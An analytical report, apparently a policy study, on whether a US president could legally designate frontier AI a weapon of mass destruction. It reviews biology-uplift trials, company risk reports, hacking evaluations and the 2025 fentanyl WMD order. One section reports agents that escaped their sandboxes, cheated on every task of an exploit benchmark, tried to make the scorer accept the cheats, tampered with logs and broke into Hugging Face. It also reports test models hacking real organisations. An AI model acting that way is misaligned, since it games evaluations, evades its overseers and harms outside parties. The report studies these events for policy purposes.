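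But the clause covers only weapons, and a general-purpose model isn't one just because somebody could misuse it. The clause adds nothing in the pathogen case, since biological weapons are already on the list. When agents cut off power to hospitals, the UN definition could cover an attack that all four American statutes miss, provided the attack code is a weapon and enough people die. Even then, the WMD would be the code that did the damage rather than the model. The same model can also be used for harmless work such as summarising contracts, so it has no fixed destructive effect to compare with a bomb's.

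The clause is also vague about scale. Kallenborn cites the murder of Georgi Markov, whose killer used an umbrella to inject a pellet of the poison ricin. If a new weapon only has to match that attack, every handgun is a WMD, and Kallenborn concludes that the definition would be useless for analysis. If it has to match an atomic bomb, a swarm armed with grenades wouldn't qualify. A sensible compromise, though not one the clause contains, would compare the new weapon with a chemical or biological weapon in an attack meant to kill a crowd. A large swarm or a deadly attack on infrastructure might pass that test.

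International practice offers little help in deciding whether AI qualifies. The category has grown since 1948, but the additions that Mauroni, Kallenborn and colleagues (2021) describe in *A Weapons of Mass Destruction Strategy for the 21st Century* were non-lethal chemical and biological weapons, such as the bacteria that cause Q fever, and all belonged to types already on the list. Mauroni and colleagues named cyber weapons that spread out of control and autonomous drone swarms as possible new members, but they endorsed neither and called for a debate on "which, if any" should join.

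## Evidence that frontier AI could cause or enable mass casualties

There is no public record of anyone using frontier AI to kill a large number of people, so the evidence that someone could is indirect. It comes from experiments with volunteers, tests that AI companies run on their own models, and a few incidents in which AI agents broke into real computers. The biological evidence is about AI as an adviser, so at most it could support a statement that AI enables mass casualties. A statement that AI is itself a weapon would have to rest mainly on the hacking evidence, where the software does the damage directly.

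### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment on whether AI helps beginners do risky biology. From June to August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

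Participants had 39 sessions of four hours each to complete five tasks, which together modelled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless virus. Staff set the goals but gave no instructions, so participants had to work out the methods themselves. The main measure was how many participants completed the three central tasks.

| Completed the three central tasks | With AI | Internet only |
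|---|---|---|
| What the researchers assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| What experts and skilled forecasters predicted | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| What happened | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |

Everyone had expected AI to more than double the success rate, but it made no detectable difference. So few people finished in either group, though, that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers calculated that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

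The researchers found some signs of a smaller effect. In a pooled analysis of all five tasks, added afterwards, AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have had no effect, but a tenfold improvement looks very unlikely. The group with AI was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. On the task of keeping human cells alive, 68.8% of the group with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

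Even the nine people who finished were a long way from having a weapon. They did simplified tasks one at a time, and they didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. But five of the nine had no AI, so some novices can evidently get through difficult laboratory work with a search engine. Any uplift from AI is in addition to what novices can already do without it.

### Is laboratory skill still the bottleneck?

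A second study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), used models of the same generation and found a much larger effect. Novices worked on biology problems at a computer, with no laboratory work. Some of the problems took up to 13 hours. Ten participants came from fields such as English and philosophy, and 47 had technical backgrounds.

Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Experts working without AI also took four of the tests, and the novices with AI outscored them on three. This comparison may overstate the novices' relative performance, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, which suggests that participants ignored good answers or made them worse. About 90% of participants said they had little difficulty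 getting sensitive information from the models despite the safeguards.

The results may differ because biology depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by watching and practising. A chatbot can explain how to handle cells, but a beginner may still contaminate them. In the laboratory trial, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that video conveys this sort of skill better than text does. If they're right, a terrorist with an excellent chatbot would still need months of practice or a trained accomplice.

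But some of the trial's results point the other way. The organisers had expected cell culture to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet-only group managed it. AI also seemed to help most with this task. Participants did much worse at assembling DNA, where the models often gave them incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. A better model could fix this, because the problem was bad information rather than a lack of dexterity.

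Participants may also have used the models badly. Forty percent of those with AI access never uploaded an image to a model. But heavier users did no better at cell culture than lighter users.

So laboratory skill probably was an obstacle in 2025, though not the only one. The trial can't show how much of that obstacle remains, because the models it tested are now well over a year old. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. A president would be wrong to cite the trial as proof that chatbots are harmless, or the computer study as proof that anyone can now make a plague.

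### What the companies say about their own models

AI companies publish a system card with each major model, a document describing what the model can do and how they tested it. Anthropic's cards use two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches "CB-1" if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use a known weapon. It reaches "CB-2", which concerns new weapons, if it could replace top experts or greatly speed up their work.

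Anthropic's conclusions became less reassuring during 2026. For Claude Mythos Preview, the model it held back in April, Anthropic ran one trial on writing virology protocols and another on planning a biological catastrophe. In the second, no participant produced a plan that graders judged both credible to carry out and greatly improved by the model's help, according to *CB Threat Models*, an online digest of the model's system card. The digest also lists the model's weaknesses, including overcomplicating plans and failing to tell workable approaches from unworkable ones.

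In June, Anthropic judged that the next model, Mythos 5, also did not reach CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also said that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". A well-resourced group might already employ biologists and own a laboratory, so the novices' difficulties in Massachusetts are weak evidence of what such a group could do with AI.

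Anthropic then changed its threshold for new weapons in its August *Risk Report* (2026), which makes earlier and later judgments harder to compare. The September *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 again put the model above CB-1 and below CB-2.

MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, a critique from outside the company, does not accept the second half of that judgment. It notes that the newest automated test for CB-2 that MCNAIR knew of dated from May, before Mythos 5 or Mythos 5.1 came out. It asks for new tests, larger trials with people and independent risk assessments. The complaint is fair, because old tests are weak evidence when a company is less and less sure that its model falls below a threshold.

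OpenAI and Google share Anthropic's concern. In 2025 OpenAI began treating some of its new models as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, though it said it lacked definitive proof that they could help a novice cause severe harm. Google reported the same year that its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think model had reached an early-warning level for help with CBRN weapons.

These classifications are compatible with the results of the laboratory trial, which measured what 153 particular people did with older models. Anthropic said that it "treats" Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, which is a decision about how strongly to guard the model. A company should make that decision before it has proof of the danger, because an epidemic might be what provides the proof.

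The safeguards also affect how much of this help reaches the public. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of one underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on biology and hacking, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. The worst case in the system cards therefore mostly involves someone stealing the model, bypassing the safeguards or gaining approval under false pretences.

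Nobody in any of these studies made a weapon. Together, the studies are decent evidence that AI could help a capable group make a biological or chemical weapon, and weaker evidence that it could help a lone beginner do so.

### How good Claude Mythos Preview was at hacking

A hacker needs to find a flaw in software and then write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to do something the owner doesn't want. Anthropic said in April 2026 that its model Mythos Preview was much better at both. It gave the model to selected companies and agencies through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their software.

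Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and concluded that Anthropic's claims about exploits were right, though some people had suspected marketing. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests into one index, on which Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the same trend.

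The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. The number of serious flaws reported at 21 large organisations rose to 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent that much on them. The maintainers of curl, which is widely used and heavily checked software, had already scanned it with other AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms.

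A model that is skilled at writing exploits may still be unable to carry out a whole attack. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview on simulated networks where an attacker has to complete many steps in order. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it reported a significant improvement over earlier models. Tom Quinn reported for the technology site DIGIT that AISI couldn't tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

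The most relevant of these simulations for mass casualties is "Cooling Tower", an attack on an industrial control system, the kind of computer that runs physical machinery. Epoch AI noted that Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model AISI had tried failed all ten. This result makes the example of agents releasing gas from a chemical plant less far-fetched than it would have been a year earlier, though success in a simulation doesn't mean that a model could wreck a real power station.

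Other companies' models have since caught up in at least some respects. In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the level of hacking ability it calls Critical. With suitable tools and access, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra can find new flaws in many well-defended systems and write exploits for them without step-by-step human guidance. Under OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model reaches the Critical level if it can either write working exploits for previously unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. AISI's doubt about Mythos Preview in the spring therefore no longer describes frontier AI, though OpenAI also strengthened Astra's safeguards before releasing it.

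A still broader danger emerged in December, when Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement with OpenAI that unreleased models at both companies had helped find weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government and were hurrying to replace the affected cryptography in their own systems by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) took this as a strong sign that no collapse of cryptography is imminent. Someone who could break widely used cryptography might cause mass disruption by reading private messages or impersonating banks on a huge scale.

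None of this evidence measures deaths. To kill many people, an attacker would have to disable systems that lives depend on, such as hospital power or water treatment, for longer than the backups last. Operators could also switch some equipment to manual control. The tests show that AI can now do much of the technical work of an attack, which makes mass disruption more plausible. How often such disruption would cause mass deaths depends more on how well hospitals and waterworks can withstand it than on the model.

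### Senator Warner and the classified systems

Senator Mark Warner, the vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said at a hearing on 11 June 2026 that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who leads the military's Cyber Command and the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects classified networks.

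Warner was repeating what someone else had told him, and none of the four witnesses, who came from a technology trade association and three policy institutes, was in a position to confirm it. The hearing, the Senate Banking Committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026), was mainly about innovation and affordability. Warner told the story to support his argument for mandatory testing of frontier models before release.

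Later in June, an unnamed US official gave a milder version in the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). The official said that when Anthropic and US intelligence agencies tested the model together, it found flaws in highly secure government systems within hours, but that this didn't mean it could exploit them in that time. On this account, Warner may have confused finding flaws with using them to break in. However, the official didn't say that the model had failed to break in, and the NSA declined to comment.

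When Shashank Joshi quoted Warner's remark in *The Economist*, some social media users took it to mean that an AI had hacked the NSA. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* explained that this was a test on the government's own networks. Joshi wrote that reading the quotation literally would be a mistake. He thought the result surely depended on using Mythos with other tools "under very particular conditions", and he regretted leaving out the caveats.

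Mythos's abilities may also not have been unique. More than 100 cybersecurity specialists and executives signed a letter asking the administration to lift restrictions on Anthropic's models. They described the models as "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". The signers wanted access to the models, so they had a reason to play down the danger. But if they were right, the government has a wider problem, because other models could do the same thing.

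Mythos most likely found real flaws in classified systems quickly, while working with insiders' permission and perhaps their help. That would alarm anyone who keeps secrets on those systems, but it doesn't show that an outsider could get in, and it has no direct connection to mass death. A president who used Warner's sentence to support declaring AI a weapon of mass destruction would be relying on a second-hand claim that an official has already qualified.

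### Agents that attacked without orders

The best evidence about independent agents comes from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website people use to share AI models. Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, spent six days at OpenAI examining the break-in. They published their findings in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

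OpenAI had been testing the agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 real software flaws for which a model has to write exploits. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, but about 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorised message board.

Within four hours, the agents had developed a way to cheat on every task in the test, according to a summary that Greenblatt (2026) posted the day after the report. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept the cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly, it seems, to learn how the test was scored.

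No person ordered this attack, so it is a real example of AI acting independently. It also shows that a large group of agents can divide up a hacking project and keep it going for days, an ability Amodei assumed in his warning about a swarm. But the agents broke into only one company, for a test score. They did not cause mass death or mass disruption, and they showed no sign of trying to hurt anyone. This offers little reassurance, because agents with an equally trivial goal could do serious damage if pursuing it led them into a hospital's network.

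The investigation was short and took place on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI also removed some material before publication, though Wijk and colleagues say none of it was important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. OpenAI published its own findings on the same day. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company still hadn't disclosed everything.

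Anthropic later disclosed similar incidents involving its own models. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* reported that the models had been told to hack their way to a hidden piece of information in a fictional exercise, but compromised three real organisations instead. Anthropic said the models used "basic techniques", such as exploiting weak passwords. A well-run power company should be able to stop that kind of attack, but some power companies are poorly run and might not.

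## The legal force of a presidential designation and the fentanyl precedent

A president could call AI a WMD in a speech, a social media post, a memorandum to officials or an executive order. The legal force of the statement depends less on its form than on whether the president is telling the executive branch to do something, and whether the Constitution or an act of Congress allows that instruction.

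### From a speech to an order

Trump's new name for AI, "super intelligence", became binding on federal agencies only when he signed Executive Order 14434 on 29 September 2026. He had proposed the name at the UN General Assembly about a week earlier, then asked his followers on Truth Social to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". The first option won 65% of more than 50,000 votes, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026).

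Even for agencies, the order applies only to new letters, websites, reports and similar documents. It leaves existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants unchanged, according to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026). Trump couldn't rewrite the legal definition of AI, so he used it for the new term and told his science adviser to propose new wording for Congress within 60 days, according to Dickey's *AI by any other name?* (2026). The proposal was due by 28 November, but there is no obvious public record of it.

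Trump's October post about "the enemy" mentioned no penalty for using the old term, and the order provided none that he could impose on a newspaper or a company. Stanciuc reported that the Justice Department had by then told its staff to use the new term, including in court filings "when appropriate". But a president's words can have influence without legal force. Elon Musk, whom no order covered, said his company's AI unit would become SpaceXSI.

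A memorandum can bind officials as firmly as an executive order. The Justice Department's *Legal Effectiveness of a Presidential Directive, as Compared to an Executive Order* (2000) advised the White House that the legal effect of a president's action depends on its substance, not the document's title. It cited a 1945 opinion that a letter from Franklin Roosevelt stating the government's policy on certain strategic materials had the force of law.

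Some presidential documents have no legal force. The Justice Department's *Status of Presidential Memorandum Addressing the Use of Polygraphs* (2009) concluded that an undated memorandum from Lyndon Johnson about lie detectors didn't bind anyone, because Johnson never issued it as a directive and nobody at the time understood it to have legal effect.

The two opinions together suggest that a post on Truth Social could be a binding directive if it clearly ordered an official to do something the law allowed. A post saying only that AI is a WMD would contain no such order.

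### Presidential words in court

A presidential speech that orders nothing can still be used as evidence in a lawsuit. In his first term, Trump issued a proclamation restricting travel from several countries, most of them mainly Muslim. Opponents cited his statements as proof that he was acting against a religion, which the Constitution forbids. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Supreme Court's majority largely set those statements aside, while Justice Sonia Sotomayor listed them in her dissent. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, describes the case in discussing the work of Katherine Shaw, a law professor who found that courts have no clear framework for handling presidents' statements.

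Shaw argues that judges should usually give no legal effect to words a president uses to persuade or rally the public. She makes exceptions for statements in which a president clearly means to take a legal position, for cases about foreign relations or national security, and for cases that depend on the government's purpose. A statement calling AI a WMD would concern national security, so a judge who agreed with Shaw might well consider it.

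A president's statements could hurt the government in court as easily as help it. If Trump designated AI a WMD and an AI company sued, its lawyers would surely quote his September posts calling the danger a "HOAX". The posts wouldn't invalidate the order by themselves, but government lawyers would have to explain why he had changed his mind, at least if the case depended on his purpose.

### Undoing a designation

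A designation wouldn't lapse when the president left office. Under the 2000 opinion, a directive stays in force until a president changes it, unless the document provides otherwise. The next president could revoke the designation with a signature, as Trump did with Biden's order on AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) still lists as an achievement that he immediately "eliminated" Biden's AI policies. Revoking a WMD designation might be more awkward politically, since the press would report that the new president thinks AI isn't so dangerous after all. If the president had only made a statement, a successor would have nothing to revoke and could simply take a different position.

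### The steel mills

*Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) is the leading case on how much a president can do by order. When a labour dispute threatened steel production during the Korean War, Harry Truman signed an executive order to take control of the mills, and the owners sued. According to the National Constitution Center, the Supreme Court held that Truman had acted unconstitutionally because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's duty to carry out the laws "refutes the idea that he is to be a lawmaker".

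Lawyers today rely most on the separate opinion of Justice Robert Jackson, which the Open Casebook excerpts. Jackson sorted presidential actions by their relation to what Congress wants:

- With authorisation from Congress, a president's power is at its maximum.
- If Congress has been silent, the president is in a "zone of twilight" and can rely only on independent powers, whose limits may be uncertain.
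- A president who defies Congress has the least power, and can rely only on whatever the Constitution gives the president alone.

An order designating AI a WMD could contain instructions of all three kinds. Telling the Pentagon to train for AI attacks would be legally safe, because the president commands the armed forces and Congress funds their training. An order to seize a company's data centres would look much like Truman's seizure of the steel mills, unless the president could point to a statute that allowed it, most likely one of the emergency laws used for economic sanctions. If the president told prosecutors to treat every frontier model as a WMD under the criminal statute, the order would conflict with a definition that Congress wrote, and calling it a designation would not change that.

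A judge would therefore examine each instruction separately. A court would probably never review the designation on its own, because a company would have trouble showing that the label had harmed it until an agency acted on the label.

### The fentanyl order, clause by clause

Trump signed Executive Order 14367, *Designating Fentanyl as a Weapon of Mass Destruction* (2025), on 15 December 2025. It takes up two pages of the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

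Section 1 of the order gives three reasons: fentanyl has killed hundreds of thousands of Americans, its sale funds violence by cartels and terrorist groups, and enemies could use it as a weapon for "concentrated, large-scale terror attacks". Only the last reason describes anything like a WMD attack, and it is plausible. In 2002 Russian forces released a fentanyl derivative as a gas in a Moscow theatre where Chechen terrorists were holding hostages. The gas killed more than 110 of the hostages, as Del Terzo and Dunne recount. But the designation covers the ordinary drug trade as well as fentanyl prepared for an attack.

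The designation is a single sentence. Trump cited only "the Constitution and the laws of the United States" as his authority. He named no statute that lets a president add to the WMD category, and he didn't say which of the four statutory definitions he meant. The practical content is in Section 2, where he tells agencies to "take appropriate action" and gives five specific instructions. The "Secretary of War" in the order is the Secretary of Defense, under the administration's new name for the department.

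| Instruction | What officials could already do | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| (a) The Attorney General must immediately pursue fentanyl investigations and prosecutions | Prosecute traffickers and seek heavier sentences under drug law | Very little, beyond a push to make these cases a priority |
| (b) The State and Treasury departments must pursue the assets and banks of those involved | Freeze traffickers' assets under an order Biden issued in 2021 | A possible second route through WMD sanctions, if fentanyl legally qualifies |
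| (c) The Secretary of War and the Attorney General must decide whether fentanyl justifies lending military resources to the Justice Department | Arrange such help in a WMD emergency under 10 U.S.C. 282 | A duty to consider whether fentanyl creates one |
| (d) The Secretary of War must add fentanyl to directives on chemical incidents at home | Revise those directives at any time | A definite instruction to do it |
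| (e) The Secretary of Homeland Security must identify smuggling networks using intelligence on WMD threats | Investigate smugglers by ordinary means | An instruction to apply WMD intelligence to a drug problem |

Del Terzo and Dunne call instruction (a) "largely hortatory", meaning that it mostly urges the Attorney General to do what was already part of the job. They also doubt that instruction (b) adds much to existing sanctions, though they think a WMD offence could help the government confiscate property permanently instead of only freezing it. Instruction (c) only requires two officials to make a decision, and that decision could be no.

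Instruction (d) may be on the firmest legal ground, because it doesn't require a strained reading of any statute. The military has a rapid response team for chemical and biological incidents, and adding fentanyl to its directives could widen the range of emergencies it responds to.

Instruction (e) is more doubtful. Homeland Security's office for countering WMD argued in a 2019 memo that it could use its resources against fentanyl, but the law that set up the office doesn't clearly give it that job. In 2025, before Trump signed the order, Representative Lauren Boebert introduced a bill, H.R. 128, that would have the office treat fentanyl as a WMD, which suggests she thought a statute was necessary. Money may have been part of the designation's appeal. Filter's *Trump Designates Fentanyl a Weapon of Mass Destruction*, which is hostile to the order, describes the designation as the result of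 at least seven years of official efforts to tap into counter-WMD funding.

Section 3 defines both designated substances. "Illicit fentanyl" is fentanyl that people make, distribute or dispense in violation of the Controlled Substances Act, or possess with intent to do so. A hospital's supply is therefore not a WMD, although the molecule is identical. The definition sets no minimum quantity, so read literally it covers a single street pill in a user's pocket, because a dealer distributed it illegally.

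The order defines "core precursor chemicals" more loosely, as the chemicals that create illicit fentanyl, "such as Piperidone or other Piperidone-based substances". It doesn't give a full list or say whether chemicals bought for lawful use count. Brookings' *Will designating fentanyl as a WMD misfire?* suggests that the vagueness may be deliberate, since traffickers alter their formulas to escape any fixed list. But the vagueness also means a chemical company can't tell when the government might accuse it of supplying WMD ingredients.

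Under Section 4, agencies must carry out the order "consistent with applicable law" and with whatever money Congress has provided. The order supplies no funds and leaves agencies' legal powers unchanged. It also gives nobody a right to sue the government to enforce it, so a family that lost a child to fentanyl couldn't use it to make the Attorney General open a case. Defendants and banks would keep any rights they already had to challenge the government.

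### What followed in 2026

No prosecution of a fentanyl trafficker for a WMD offence seems to have become public in 2026, and the fentanyl cases that were made public look like ordinary drug cases. In January, five weeks after the order, a Sacramento grand jury indicted a man for possessing fentanyl with intent to distribute and for two gun offences, according to the DEA's *Mexican National Residing in Sacramento Indicted for Drug Trafficking and Firearms Offenses* (2026). In September the agency announced another case under the headline *Three Defendants Charged with Fentanyl Trafficking* (2026).

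A more revealing indictment, from Dayton, Ohio, charges two Chinese chemical companies and six Chinese nationals over an alleged conspiracy that ran until March 2026, well after the order. California Insider lists three charges: conspiring to make and distribute fentanyl, conspiring to launder money, and attempting to give material support to the Gulf Cartel. None of these is a WMD charge, though the case seems a natural one for it because the alleged conspirators supplied the kind of precursor chemicals that the order had designated.

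The Bureau's *US Indictment Says China's Fentanyl Suppliers Engineered Addiction Through Cartels* reports that the last charge was the first to accuse Chinese chemical suppliers of trying to support a designated terrorist organisation. Prosecutors could bring it because the government had formally listed a cartel as a foreign terrorist organisation, and Congress has made it a crime to support a group on that list. The WMD designation apparently gave prosecutors in Dayton nothing to use, because no statute attaches a crime to a president's list of WMD.

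Officials had also used the WMD label before any order existed. In May 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi announced 16 arrests in a fentanyl case and said that traffickers were flooding American cities with "a weapon of mass destruction, fentanyl", according to CTV News. That remark had no legal effect, and the charges since the order look much as one would expect without it. A few cases can't settle whether the order changed charging, because federal prosecutors bring so many fentanyl cases. Still, the Justice Department would probably publicise its first WMD conviction for drug dealing.

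It's much harder to tell what the military did. The order set no deadline for the decision on military resources or for the revised directives, and it didn't require officials to publish either, so public silence would be weak evidence that nothing happened. The same is true of any intelligence that Homeland Security gathered. Budgets are a better place to look for a lasting effect, since the order provided no money and Congress would have to approve any new spending. The courts are unlikely to settle what the designation means until someone faces a charge or penalty that depends on it.

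### Supporters and critics

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a hawkish think tank in Washington, welcomed the order. In the FDD's *Trump Signs Executive Order Designating Fentanyl a Weapon of Mass Destruction* (2025), Andrea Stricker argued that skilled terrorists or governments could spread fentanyl through the air and kill large numbers of people. She expected the order to make stronger tools available for finding and stopping shipments. Her colleague Josh Birenbaum was more cautious and thought the order could help destabilise the cartels, but only if the government made enforcement a priority and funded it.

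Stricker is right about the danger, as the Moscow theatre siege showed. But Human Rights Watch's *Trump Labels Fentanyl ‘Weapon of Mass Destruction’* points out that domestic and international law already allow governments to respond if someone uses fentanyl as a chemical weapon. The designation therefore adds least in the case of a chemical attack, which is its best justification. Any new power would have to come from applying WMD tools to ordinary trafficking, and Human Rights Watch fears that this would bring soldiers into American policing. It cites National Guard deployments in several cities and the administration's strikes on alleged drug boats, though both began before the order.

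According to Brookings, officials in Trump's first administration considered the same designation but dropped it after the Drug Enforcement Administration and other agencies objected that their existing tools were adequate. The charges brought in 2026 fit that assessment. Brookings also notes that WMD plots are very rare while fentanyl dealing is widespread, so investigators can't treat every sale like a plot to set off a radiological bomb. It warns that if governments started calling one drug after another a WMD, they could weaken controls on real nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

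FDD's best reply is probably Birenbaum's condition. A label can shift attention and money within a government even if it changes no statute, and that effect might take years to appear. So far there is little sign of it in the public record, at least in the courts.

### Redrafting the order for AI

Section 3 of the fentanyl order would be hard to adapt to AI. Trump could write "illicit fentanyl" because Congress had already decided which fentanyl is illegal. Drug law lets hospitals use it and forbids dealers to sell it. No federal statute divides AI models into legal and illegal ones in this way, so "illicit AI" has no settled meaning.

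The drafter could borrow the existing statutory definition of AI, as the "super intelligence" order did. That definition covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet goals that people set. Using it would make every spam filter and film recommendation system a WMD. An order designating "super intelligence" would be just as broad, because the phrase means all AI in current federal usage, although it might sound limited to some dangerous future machine.

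So the drafter has to define a narrower class, which could be based on the computing power used in training, what the model can do in tests, or how people use it.

The order might define the class by computing power, for example as "any AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations". Biden's 2023 order used that threshold to decide which companies had to report to the government. A company knows roughly how much computing it has used, so it can tell in advance whether its model falls in the class. But the amount of computing is only loosely related to danger. The threshold would include a huge model that is bad at biology and miss a small one trained to design viruses. Biden's order set a lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Engineers also keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing, so dangerous models would gradually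 fall below any fixed threshold, while old and unremarkable ones stayed above it.

**Tested capability.** The order might instead cover "any AI model that federal tests show can substantially help a non-expert make a CBRN weapon, or can disable critical infrastructure". This definition is much closer to the actual worry, and the government already has some basis for the testing it requires. Trump's June 2026 order on voluntary vetting provides for classified benchmarks for AI models, according to AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, but it focuses on cybersecurity, and the tests may cover little biology.

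If the tests and pass marks are classified, a company might not know that its model was a WMD until an official told it, and a small developer might never find out. Brookings made the same complaint about precursor chemicals. An untested model would also fall outside the class, which would give developers a reason to avoid voluntary tests.

The drafter would also have to decide whether to test models with their safeguards on. If officials tested the model behind Anthropic's Fable and Mythos without safeguards, both versions could qualify as WMD, including Fable, which anybody can use. If they left the safeguards on, Fable might not qualify, even though someone who stole the weights could probably remove them. Testing without safeguards makes more sense if the main fear is theft rather than an ordinary customer with bad intentions, for whom testing with safeguards is the better fit.

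**Use.** A third version would cover "any AI system that a person uses, or intends to use, to violate section 175, 229 or 2332a of title 18", the federal crimes concerning biological weapons, chemical weapons and WMD. This is the nearest equivalent of "illicit fentanyl", since a model would count as a WMD only if someone used it, or intended to use it, for one of these crimes. It would also spare AI companies and their law-abiding customers.

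It mostly applies when somebody is already committing a grave crime, for which the government needs no new label. It would not cover the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because no person ordered the attack, or a cyberattack that killed hospital patients by cutting off the power, because that breaks none of the three laws. The drafter could add the federal law against hacking, but then a teenager who used a chatbot to break into a classmate's email would count as using a weapon of mass destruction.

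| AI system | Existing legal definition of AI | Computing power above 10^26 | Tested capability | Criminal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A spam filter | Yes | No | No | No |
| A public frontier chatbot that someone uses lawfully | Yes | Very likely | Depends on whether testers remove the safeguards | No |
| A small model that designs viruses, in a university laboratory | Yes | Probably not | Yes, if officials test it | No |
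| A stolen copy of a frontier model | Yes | Very likely | Probably | Only if the thief means to use it in an attack |
| An old chatbot that helps a terrorist plan a gas attack | Yes | Probably not | Probably not | Yes |

Tested capability is the best of the three bases for an order meant to prevent an attack. But it would cover products that American companies openly sell by subscription, and a president would have to explain why it is legal to sell something the order calls a WMD. The drafter could exempt models that companies hold lawfully, just as the fentanyl order spares hospitals. Hospitals can rely on a drug licensing system, but no general licensing law defines what it means to hold a frontier AI model lawfully.

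Congress could supply the missing statute. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on AI "superintelligence" (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). If Congress passed a similar ban, a president could define illicit AI as AI that violates that law, much as Trump did with fentanyl, but the WMD label would add little once the technology was already banned.

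The five instructions would also need changes. The instruction to "pursue investigations and prosecutions into fentanyl trafficking" worked because trafficking was already a crime. An AI version could order the Attorney General to prosecute hackers or people who steal model weights, but owning a powerful model breaks no general federal law. The sanctions instruction could name foreign groups that steal models if it relied on separate emergency powers. The instruction on military resources would depend on section 282's definition of a WMD, which probably excludes software.

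Instruction (d) would be the easiest to adapt. The Pentagon could immediately start adding AI-driven attacks to its plans for domestic emergencies. Homeland Security could look for networks trying to steal or misuse frontier models, although the doubts about what its WMD office may do would be at least as serious as they are for fentanyl. The drafter would also have to decide whether to copy the wording on precursors. The obvious equivalent is advanced computer chips, but the same kind of chip can train a frontier model, forecast the weather or run a video game. If the order said only "such as advanced chips", a company that sold them would be at least as unsure of its legal position as a company that sells piperidone is now.

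## Sanctions, export controls and other economic powers

A president worried about foreigners stealing or misusing AI would probably start with financial and trade restrictions, because Congress has already given the executive branch wide powers to impose them. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets a president block property and transactions with a foreign link during a declared national emergency. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before anyone sends certain goods, software or technology abroad or to foreign persons. Neither law requires the president to call AI a WMD. In June 2026 the Trump administration forced two of Anthropic's best models offline with a letter issued under the export law.

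### How a national emergency works

Declaring a national emergency allows the president to use powers that Congress has put in other statutes, but the declaration itself gives no direct power over anybody's property. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 sets the procedure, and the WMD emergency that Bill Clinton declared in 1994 has gone through most of that procedure.

| Step | What the law requires | The WMD emergency |
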